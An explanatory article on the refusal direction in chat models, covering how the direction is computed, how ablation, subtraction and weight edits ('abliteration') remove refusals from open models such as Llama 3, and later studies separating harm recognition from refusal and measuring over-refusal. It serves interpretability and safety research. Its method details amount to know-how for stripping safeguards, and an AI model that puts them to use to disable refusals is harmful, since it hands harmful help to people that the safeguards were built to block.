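# The refusal direction in safety-aligned language models

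## How chat models process a request and learn to refuse

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama Chat, is a language model trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and decline requests its developers consider harmful. The refusal direction is a signal inside such a model, close to a single direction in the space of its internal numbers, that strongly controls whether the model declines. Arditi and colleagues gave the idea its present form in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), where erasing the signal made open models answer requests they normally refuse. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. It matters for safety because anyone with access to a model's internals can look for the signal, and what they learn can help them remove or strengthen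 a safeguard.

### From request to first word

Before a chat model processes a request such as "Tell me how to make a pie", software wraps it in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the answer should start. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request, but they come after the full request, so the model can gather information about it at those positions. Much of the research on refusal focuses on these tokens.

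Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its activation. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The activation then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96), and each layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how the word "pie" can influence what the model computes at the end of the prompt. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe its usual work as transforming features and retrieving facts. Both parts add their output to what was already there:

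activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This lets researchers studying refusal split an activation into the contributions of individual components and ask which ones made the difference. It also means that a change they make partway through the stack carries forward to everything computed afterwards.

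After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Arditi and Obeso (2023) found in *Refusal mechanisms* that Llama 2 scores "Sure" higher than "Sorry" as the first word when the request is for a pie, but lower when it is for a bomb. A good part of refusal is therefore visible before the model produces any text.

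### Concepts as directions

If a model's activations held only two numbers, each activation would be a point on a map, some steps east and some steps north of the origin. If east were the direction for some concept, an activation 4 steps east and 3 steps north would have a projection of 4 on that direction, which is its distance east. Researchers treat the projection as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. Directional ablation moves the point to 0 east and 3 north, which deletes the concept and leaves everything else unchanged. Steering moves the point further east, for example to 6 east and 3 north.

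Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, regardless of distance. The point 4 steps east and 3 steps north of the origin is 5 steps away from it, so its cosine similarity with east is 4/5, or 0.8. A point due north would score 0, and a point due west would score −1. For an activation **a** and a direction **r** of length 1, the projection is the dot product **a**·**r** (the sum of the products of matching entries), and the cosine similarity is **a**·**r** divided by the length of **a**. Ablation replaces **a** with **a** − (**a**·**r**)**r**. Steering replaces it with **a** + *c***r**, where *c* sets the strength.

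The map differs from a real model in two ways. First, a concept's direction in a real model seldom lines up with any one entry of the list. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that use it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Second, a real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a value of 0.3 is strong evidence of a relationship, while a value near zero is expected by chance. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* how this weakened an earlier claim that models keep unrelated concepts perpendicular, because random concepts passed the same test.

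The usual way to find a direction, called difference-in-means, is to average the activations on prompts that have some property and subtract the average on prompts that lack it. The resulting direction captures whatever separates the two sets, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that occur together with the concept can contaminate it. For example, if every harmful prompt in a set were also longer than every harmless one, the direction would partly encode length.

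The idea of a refusal direction draws on the linear representation hypothesis, which combines several claims. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates them: a simple classifier can read the concept from activations, moving activations along the direction changes the output, and activations are sums of such directions. A concept can meet one of these conditions and fail another. The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every concept this way, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Results also depend on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, simple classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when identifying pieces as black or white, but 99% when identifying them as "my piece" or "your piece". Barez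 and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only or the complete structure behind refusal.

### Training a model to refuse

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, but doesn't teach it to act as an assistant that refuses requests. Developers add refusal afterwards, starting with supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed into a larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Safety examples can be a small share of the data. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses 200 in a set of 2,000, and *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset meant to reduce needless refusals, keeps roughly the same ratio.

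Preference training usually follows. *Red-teaming language models via activation engineering* (Panickssery, 2023) quotes Meta's description of the process for Llama 2. Annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw out unsafe behaviour, then chose the safest of several model responses under a set of guidelines. Meta used these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers for safety, and then used reinforcement learning to shift the chat model towards high-scoring answers. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) notes that some developers run supervised safety training both before and after this stage.

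The usual side effect of training a model to refuse is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model can fit its training examples by reacting to alarming words without considering what the person wants, and harmless requests can contain the same words. The XSTest test set checks for this with safe questions worded like unsafe ones. Stock refusal phrases in the training answers seem to contribute by encouraging the model to rely on superficial cues. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the stock refusal statement from the explanation that follows it, and finds that training on the explanation alone reduces false refusals with little loss of safety. To reduce over-refusal, developers also train models on borderline prompts, safe requests that look like attacks, paired with helpful answers.

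Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, is common, but models that do it more are not reliably safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation between a model's over-refusal and its compliance with harmful requests (r = -0.032). Twenty-one models are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but Airavata, which had the highest over-refusal rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. The tradeoff is easier to see within a single model, because a method that makes the model more likely to refuse all requests will also make it refuse some harmless ones. Most of the steering experiments below had this problem.

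### Counting refusals

A claim that an intervention "removes refusal" is only as reliable as the method used to count refusals. The method that takes the least compute uses only the first word of the response. Arditi and Obeso subtract the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "Sorry", which requires no generated text and cleanly separated their harmful requests from their harmless ones. For full answers, researchers commonly search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant" and count any match as a refusal.

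Phrase matching counts some non-answers as answers and some answers as refusals. A model damaged by an intervention may produce gibberish, which counts as an answer because it contains no apology. A cheerful reply that avoids the harmful part of the question also counts as an answer. In Panickssery's post, a steered Llama 2 described the Democratic party while repeating "I'm just an AI", and a phrase list containing those words would have scored this as a refusal.

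Researchers therefore also judge the content of answers. In the blog post that preceded their paper *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues scored each answer by phrase matching and with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that labels a request and its answer safe or unsafe. They counted an intervention as restoring harmful behaviour only if it lowered both scores. Other studies ask a general-purpose language model whether an answer refuses or complies. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tested such a judge on 120 labelled answers, half of them edge cases, and found two mistakes (98.33% accuracy). A judge's scores can change with the wording of its instructions, and an "unsafe" label does not establish that an answer would help anyone do harm.

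Studies of attacks report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under the attack. Flaws in the scoring method affect this rate, and two papers that score differently can report different rates for the same outputs. The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker can do. Some attackers can only send prompts, as with a commercial model behind a website. They use jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Others have the model's weights, the parameters that define it, because the developer has published them. They can inspect and alter activations or edit the model permanently. Steering attacks require this second kind of access, so, as a commenter on Panickssery's post observed, GPT-4 was not exposed to them.

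### Work before 2024

In a post from the summer of 2023, Panickssery reported one of the earliest attempts to steer refusal. Panickssery built a refusal vector from paired answers, one declining a question and one responding to it, and subtracted it from the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat. The model then answered questions about politics and its own feelings that it normally declined. The vector could also measure refusal, because activations aligned with it on phrases such as "I apologize" and pointed away from it on phrases that belonged to an answer. The post gave sample answers as evidence but no success rate.

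Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a general approach to reading and controlling concepts through a model's activations in *Representation Engineering*. They paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 harmless ones and extracted the main direction in which the activations of the open model Vicuna-13B differed between them. This direction classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when the researchers added a jailbreak. Vicuna's refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 65% under a hand-written jailbreak and to 16% under an adversarial suffix, a near-nonsensical string that an algorithm had tuned to prevent refusals. Vicuna's activations evidently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when it complied.

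Zou and colleagues then steered Vicuna with the same direction. Adding it raised refusals under the suffix from 16% to 81%, but with no attack present, the share of harmless requests that Vicuna answered fell from 94% to 86%. A conditional version, which amplified the model's own reading of each request, refused 83% under the suffix and answered 88% of harmless requests. In a separate experiment, they steered Llama 2 13B Chat towards happiness, a direction with no obvious connection to harm, and its compliance with 500 harmful instructions rose from 0% to 100%.

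Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, had less success steering refusal. They computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions in which only the answer letter differed, to isolate the behaviour of interest. Steering worked on multiple-choice tests, where the 13B model's average probability of giving the refusing answer was 0.56 with the refusal vector subtracted, 0.78 with no steering and 0.86 with the vector added. It had no effect on refusal in free text from the 7B model, which GPT-4 rated 4.60, 4.62 and 4.62 on a ten-point scale under the same three conditions. Steering did change other behaviours in free text, including corrigibility (accepting correction or change). One possible reason, which the paper does not test, is that the refusal vectors came from the answer letter and were applied only after the user's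 prompt, when the model had already processed the request.

Arditi and Obeso's experiments, published in December 2023, fit that guess. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that differed only in the object to be made, ran Llama 2 7B Chat on them, and copied activations from a harmful run into a harmless one. Copying the activation at a single token after the instruction was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. The model still wrote about pies, but now called them a "harmful or illegal item", from which the two researchers inferred that it represents the task and its harmfulness separately. They traced the signal to six attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer, and averaged the heads' harmful-minus-harmless differences into one direction. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppressed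 refusal of a harmful one.

These were sample completions from one model on one narrow type of request, and the heads were only part of the mechanism. When Arditi and Obeso disabled all six heads on a harmful prompt, Llama 2 still refused strongly, so other pathways must also trigger refusal. They recalled in their 2024 post that searching for a complete circuit of components gave them a rough outline and little insight, and that they then looked for a single feature that all the pathways might share.

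## Finding the refusal direction and testing that it controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues looked for one feature that all the pathways to refusal might share. Their 2024 paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, is the one that later work builds on and challenges. They first compute a direction from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then change the activations along that direction and check whether refusals disappear or appear. This second step is essential because a direction can track harm without controlling what the model does. For example, Zou and colleagues' direction still distinguished harmful requests when a jailbreak had stopped Vicuna from refusing them.

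### Computing the direction

The researchers apply difference-in-means to a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. For each layer and token position, they compute:

**r** = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Averaging over many requests cancels most of the variation in their subject, length and wording. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful requests from published safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for everyday tasks such as writing a speech or analysing a sentence.

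The length of **r** is the distance between the two averages, so it gives a natural amount to add when steering. To measure or erase a component along **r**, researchers need a vector of length 1, **u**, which they get by dividing **r** by its length.

Suppose a model's activations held only three numbers, the harmful average was (5, 2, 1), and the harmless average was (2, −2, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives **r** = (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing by it gives **u** = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third entry is zero because the two averages agree there, so changes along **u** do not affect that number.

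### Two tests of control

Directional ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to refuse. It replaces each activation **a** with **a** − (**a**·**u**)**u**. For example, if a new request has the activation (4, 3, 2), its projection on **u** is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. Subtracting 4.8**u**, which is (2.88, 3.84, 0), leaves (1.12, −0.84, 2), whose projection on **u** is zero. The researchers do this at every layer and token, after both attention and the MLP, because otherwise a later component could write the signal back into the residual stream.

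The researchers test whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal by using activation addition, a form of steering that replaces **a** with **a** + **r**. Adding **r** to the harmless average (2, −2, 1) gives the harmful average (5, 2, 1). The activation for any one harmless request shifts by the same amount and keeps whatever else distinguishes it from other requests. The researchers add **r** only at the layer it came from, since the residual stream carries the change forward.

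| Activation in the example | Value | Projection on **u** |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful average | (5, 2, 1) | 4.6 |
| Harmless average | (2, −2, 1) | −0.4 |
| Harmless average after addition | (5, 2, 1) | 4.6 |
| New request | (4, 3, 2) | 4.8 |
| New request after ablation | (1.12, −0.84, 2) | 0 |

Each pair of a layer and a post-instruction token yields its own **r**, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose among them using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They estimated refusal from the probability that the first token of the response was one that usually begins the model's refusals. They considered only candidates that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and barely changed its predictions on harmless requests when ablated, and picked the one whose ablation reduced refusal most. They excluded the last layers,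 where a direction might represent only the "I" of "I cannot", so that ablating it would only stop the model from saying that word.

### The 13-model experiment

The paper covers 13 open chat models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The developers of Qwen and Yi used fine-tuning to teach them to refuse, while Gemma and the Llama models also went through preference training. The results below describe models from 2023 and 2024.

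To test ablation, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a test set with ten categories including malware, fraud and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

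The gap between 1% and 15% depends partly on what counts as harmful. When the researchers asked an ablated Llama 3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it offered to help but then listed the evidence that the Earth is round, so its answer was harmless even though it wasn't a refusal.

The addition test used 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, which the models normally answer. With **r** added, the models refused them and gave reasons. Gemma 7B would not list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and it turned down a request for verbs in the present continuous as "illegal and unethical". These responses don't show whether **r** makes the model treat the request as harmful or only triggers a refusal, after which the model writes the kind of justification that followed refusals in its training data.

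The researchers also checked that ablation does more than block certain phrases. They asked the ablated Llama 3 8B to repeat one of its own refusal sentences, and it did, so it could still produce the words. They then asked which of five requests it would reject. It named the same three as the unmodified model, but its reasons no longer made sense. For example, it said it would refuse to explain how to make a firebomb because the question was factual and not creative. Ablation had apparently changed the model's behavior but left its description of its own rules mostly intact, though this was a single exchange.

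### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call it necessary because the models mostly stopped refusing without it, and sufficient because adding it made the models refuse requests they would otherwise have answered. Both claims cover only the effects of intervening on these models with these requests.

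A direction can be necessary for refusal without being the only one that is. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), which finds directions by optimisation instead of averaging, reports many that pass the same tests. Removing the direction also does not always eliminate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that some components of refusal survive ablation. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 2 models with the direction removed still refused many requests when given their default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation that told them to be safe.

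How reliably adding the direction caused refusal also varied between models. On the requests used for choosing candidates, adding the chosen vector gave refusal average log-odds of 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, which is near certainty, but only 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, which is close to even odds. The larger model passed the researchers' filter because it only required a value above zero, but adding the direction had far less control over that model's first word.

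### Side effects

An intervention could stop a model from refusing just by damaging it. To check for this, Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from the weights of copies of all 13 models, then ran standard benchmarks on them. This edit, now called abliteration, is mathematically equivalent to ablation. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Range across models |
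|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science questions | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common false beliefs | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

On the first three benchmarks, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, losing 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU.

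TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark's many questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models learn to refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama 3 8B disputes the premise, while the edited version calls this "the eternal question" and suggests reasons for a cover-up. Earlier studies found the same drop after safeguards were removed by fine-tuning, which supports the explanation, but the 2024 paper did not include a direct test. If the explanation is right, the direction has some influence on whether a model disputes a false premise, as well as on whether it refuses outright.

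The researchers also tried subtracting **r** instead of ablating it. This suppressed refusal about equally well (1% of Llama 3 8B's answers were stock refusals and 16% were judged safe) but disturbed harmless conversations more. They measured the disturbance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On the unmodified Llama 3 8B's own answers to harmless requests, loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction.

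In the three-number example, subtracting **r** from the harmful average moves it to the harmless average, as intended. But subtracting **r** from the harmless average gives (−1, −6, 1), with a projection of −5.4, far below anything the model normally produces. Ablation changes the harmless average's projection only from −0.4 to 0. The change is small because the projection was already near zero, which the method does not guarantee.

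### Prompts that differ in topic

The harmful requests in the 2024 paper concern subjects such as hacking and fraud, and the harmless ones concern grammar, food and sleep, so the difference between their averages must include some difference in subject matter. The tests of control still hold, because a vector that encoded only the topic of crime should not make a model refuse to discuss yoga. But the difference in subject matter makes the direction harder to interpret, and erasing topic along with refusal could cause side effects that erasing refusal alone would not.

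The obvious remedy is to match the topics of the harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and Obeso did this on a small scale in 2023, using requests that differed only in the object to be made, and the resulting direction still controlled refusal in Llama 2. *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, an independent replication, used 1,000 pairs of requests that shared a topic but differed in intent, such as causing an allergic reaction and avoiding one. A language model scored the ablated model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1. The best direction from matched prompts scored 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the best from randomly paired prompts. Pairing affects the direction only by changing which harmless prompts are averaged, because the order of the prompts doesn't change the average.

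By contrast, *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that on the newer Qwen 3.5 2B, directions from topic-matched prompts had almost no effect on refusal, while directions from unmatched prompts removed it. The study used ten test requests and a single small model of unusual design, so it is weak evidence against matching in general. It does count against the assumption that a cleaner comparison always produces a better direction. Matching keeps differences in topic out of the direction, but it also leaves a smaller difference to estimate, and which effect matters more probably varies from model to model.

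### The search over candidates

A search over dozens or hundreds of candidate directions will tend to find one that looks good by luck. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the direction on one set of requests and reporting results on different requests. A drop from 95% to 1% on 100 new requests is also far too large to be explained by lucky selection.

The researchers rejected any candidate direction whose ablation noticeably changed predictions on harmless requests, so the directions they benchmarked had already passed a test for doing little damage. The benchmark results therefore show that these models contain a direction that can be ablated with small side effects. This may not hold for a typical difference-in-means vector, and someone who skipped the filter could get much worse results.

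A different worry is that erasing almost any direction from every layer might disrupt refusal, if refusal is fragile. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, ran the relevant control on three models, though with directions computed in another way, from how each chat model's activations on harmful requests differed from those of the base model it was trained from. Nakamura erased three of these directions and, for comparison, three random ones:

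| Model | Refusals, unmodified | Three computed directions erased | Three random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 54% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 80% | 94% |

Random directions made almost no difference, so refusal in these models is not disrupted by just any direction. In the middle column, a single computed direction was enough to eliminate refusal in Gemma, but Qwen and Llama needed many more, perhaps partly because these directions match the refusal direction only loosely. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of direction matters than of how many directions refusal requires.

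### Why zero may be the wrong target

Ablation assumes that a component of zero along **u** means the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that nothing in the method justifies this assumption. Activations are often far from the origin, and the normal value for a harmless request need not be zero. Marshall et al. claim that refusal depends on how far an activation is from a reference point, which has to be measured. This would make refusal an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant.

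If every activation in the example were ten units further along **u**, the harmless average would be (8, 6, 1) and the harmful average (11, 10, 1). Their difference would still be (3, 4, 0), so the method would find the same direction. But the two projections would be 9.6 and 14.6, and ablation would set both to zero, a value the model never produces for either kind of request. The later layers would then receive an input unlike any in training.

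The correction is to erase the component and put back the amount found in the harmless average, **s**:

**a** − (**a**·**u**)**u** + (**s**·**u**)**u**

In the original example, the request at (4, 3, 2) now ends up at (0.88, −1.16, 2). Its projection is −0.4, the same as that of an average harmless request. Marshall and colleagues then add a chosen multiple of **r**. Whatever the request was, a multiple of 0 gives the activation the normal harmless value along this direction, and a multiple of 1 gives it the normal harmful value. With simple addition, the result also depends on where the activation started. In their demonstration on Llama 3 8B, the multiple alone determined whether the model answered or refused under the corrected method, for both a career question and a hacking request. Simple addition could make the model refuse both, but a multiple of 0 changes nothing, so the model still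 refused the hacking request.

Their most striking result was with a model built on RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Ordinary ablation made it produce random characters and numbers, but with the correction it wrote fluent text and complied. The correction gave more consistent control in all ten models the team tested, although some were hard to control with any method. The best settings usually lay slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, so the correction was not exact either.

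How much this matters in practice depends on the model. When the team inspected the activations, they found that ablation changed them much more in the RWKV model than in Llama 2. That fits the small benchmark losses of the 13 models, all of which are transformers. For those models, zero was evidently close enough to the normal value. The critique still applies to anyone who ablates a direction in a new model and gets nonsense. The choice of zero may have caused the failure, so the result doesn't show whether the model represents refusal as a direction.

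### Whether later models behave alike

Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof. They said that their method of extracting the direction relied on rules of thumb and was probably not the best available, and that each of their measures of coherence was flawed in some way. They based their account of how adversarial suffixes interfere with the direction on one suffix and one model. They also warned that the main result might not hold for larger, proprietary or future models.

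Difference-in-means still finds directions that affect refusal in many open models tested later, but we can no longer assume the near-total control seen in 2024. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ablation made all four more compliant with harmful requests, but it worked less reliably than on the earlier chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5–30% of the original score, whereas the 2024 models had mostly lost less than one point.

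The chain of thought offers a plausible explanation. An ordinary chat model must decide whether to refuse by the first word of its response, which concentrates the decision at the post-instruction tokens, whereas a reasoning model can change its decision over hundreds of tokens. When Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several final answers from the same chain of thought, the answers agreed with one another much more than answers from different chains of thought for the same request. This suggests that at least some of the decision takes place during the reasoning. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, normally identified a request as disallowed in its reasoning, but after ablation it looked for innocent explanations of what the user wanted.

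In the broadest recent comparison, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied several methods, including difference-in-means, to five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release. The difference-in-means edit removed most refusals in some models, a minority in others, and none in one recent model. The newer release was more resistant in only some pairs, so there was no general trend towards robustness.

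These figures are quite noisy. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models with a different random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points across all the methods. Young also limited the length of the search and how much an edit could alter the model's first words on harmless requests. An attacker who searched longer or allowed larger changes might leave fewer refusals. So if the edit fails in one model, that doesn't establish that the model has no refusal direction or that its safeguards are secure.

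Arditi and colleagues did not establish what the direction represents, and better extraction alone would not answer that question. They named it the "refusal direction" for its effect, and noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. They could not distinguish these possibilities with their data, because the models refused almost every harmful request and answered almost every harmless one, and the researchers filtered exceptions out of their test and validation requests. An average over harmful requests was therefore nearly the same as an average over refused ones.

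Some later studies divide the prompts by the model's behaviour instead. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared requests that the models consistently refused with requests they consistently answered, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) did much the same with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. This comes closer to measuring refusal itself, but most refused requests are still harmful. Separating refusal from harmfulness requires cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

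## Whether the direction encodes harm or the decision to refuse

The effect of ablating the refusal direction depends on whether the direction encodes harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. If it encodes harm, the ablated model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. If it encodes the decision to refuse, the ablated model still represents the request as harmful but answers anyway, and a monitor could detect that representation.

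To test whether the refusal direction encodes harm or the decision to refuse, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied requests that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 handled wrongly. They concluded that the models represent the two separately and that the refusal direction mostly encodes refusal.

### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refused significantly fewer of the same harmful requests when the post-instruction tokens, which follow the request in the prompt, were missing. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last post-instruction token, which ends the prompt. Both positions can draw on every word of the request, so any difference between their activations comes from what the model has computed by each position.

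Zhao and colleagues sorted plain requests, with no jailbreaks, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful requests and the answered harmless requests formed two reference clusters at each position. The researchers then checked which cluster the model's mistakes (answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones) were closer to.

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
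|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused, while activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether it refused. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. According to their slides, this direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

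The alignment between the harm and refusal directions varies by layer and model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions in Llama 3.1 8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in some late ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found little alignment at any layer of a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction.

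Directions from different tokens could have low similarity partly because the tokens differ, so Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the model's responses. For refusal, they compared activations while the model refused harmful prompts with activations while it answered them after the original refusal direction was ablated. Because the prompts were harmful in both cases, their harmfulness could not explain the difference. In the late layers, the new direction aligned with the refusal direction computed from the prompt and was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction.

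### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them. Refusal rates alone therefore couldn't show whether a model now treated the request as harmful or was just more likely to decline.

To separate harm from refusal, the researchers used a reply inversion task. They appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer to a harmful request, which the model would normally refuse, is therefore an affirmative word, while the correct answer to a harmless request is "No", a word that also expresses refusal. The table shows two of their examples.

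| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after steering with the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

In the bomb example, the most informative one, adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", as though the request were safe. If the direction encoded harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal direction makes refusal words more likely, while the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request. If so, Gemma 7B's warning about yoga in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* was probably a justification added after the model had begun to refuse.

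A commenter on the blog version of the paper, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words, and that it would be interesting to find out whether models represent declining as a concept. They added that when a steered model is not told to choose between two words, it sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes answers with something like "No".

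In this test, "No" is both a refusal word and the answer that means "harmless", so a strong push towards refusal words could hide a weaker push towards judging the request harmful. The result is good evidence that the refusal direction affects wording more than it affects the model's assessment of harm, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect on the assessment.

Results on newer models are mixed. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. A further test on Llama matched steering strength and used random directions as a control, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb an answer. In that test, the harm direction reversed no answers and moved them towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

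It is also unclear whether a stronger harm signal is enough to cause refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that greatly amplifying a harm-recognition direction changed how a model interpreted ambiguous requests but did not make it refuse more. Zhao and colleagues found that adding their harm direction did increase refusals. Both results support a distinction between recognising harm and refusing, but they differ on how closely the two are connected.

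### How harm signals feed into refusal

If harm and refusal are separate signals, some mechanism must link the harm signal to refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active components called features, many of them interpretable. For each of seven categories of harmful request, the researchers selected features that were roughly aligned with the refusal direction and had a large estimated effect on whether the model began to refuse.

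Yeo and colleagues labelled the features that appeared on every category's list "refusal features". They labelled the rest, which were specific to some categories, "harm features". They then forced the harm features to negative values and measured the refusal features on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. For comparison, they did the same with 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

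| Measurement | Gemma: harm features | Gemma: random features | Llama: harm features | Llama: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in refusal features | 48% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of starting with "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

These models' refusals usually begin with "I." Suppressing the harm features weakened both the internal refusal signal and the refusal itself, which is evidence that those features help cause refusal.

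The labels are less certain than the effect. A feature that represented danger in general would appear on every list, so the researchers would count it as a refusal feature. They also searched only among features close to the refusal direction, so they could easily have missed a harm signal nearly perpendicular to it, like the one Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2.

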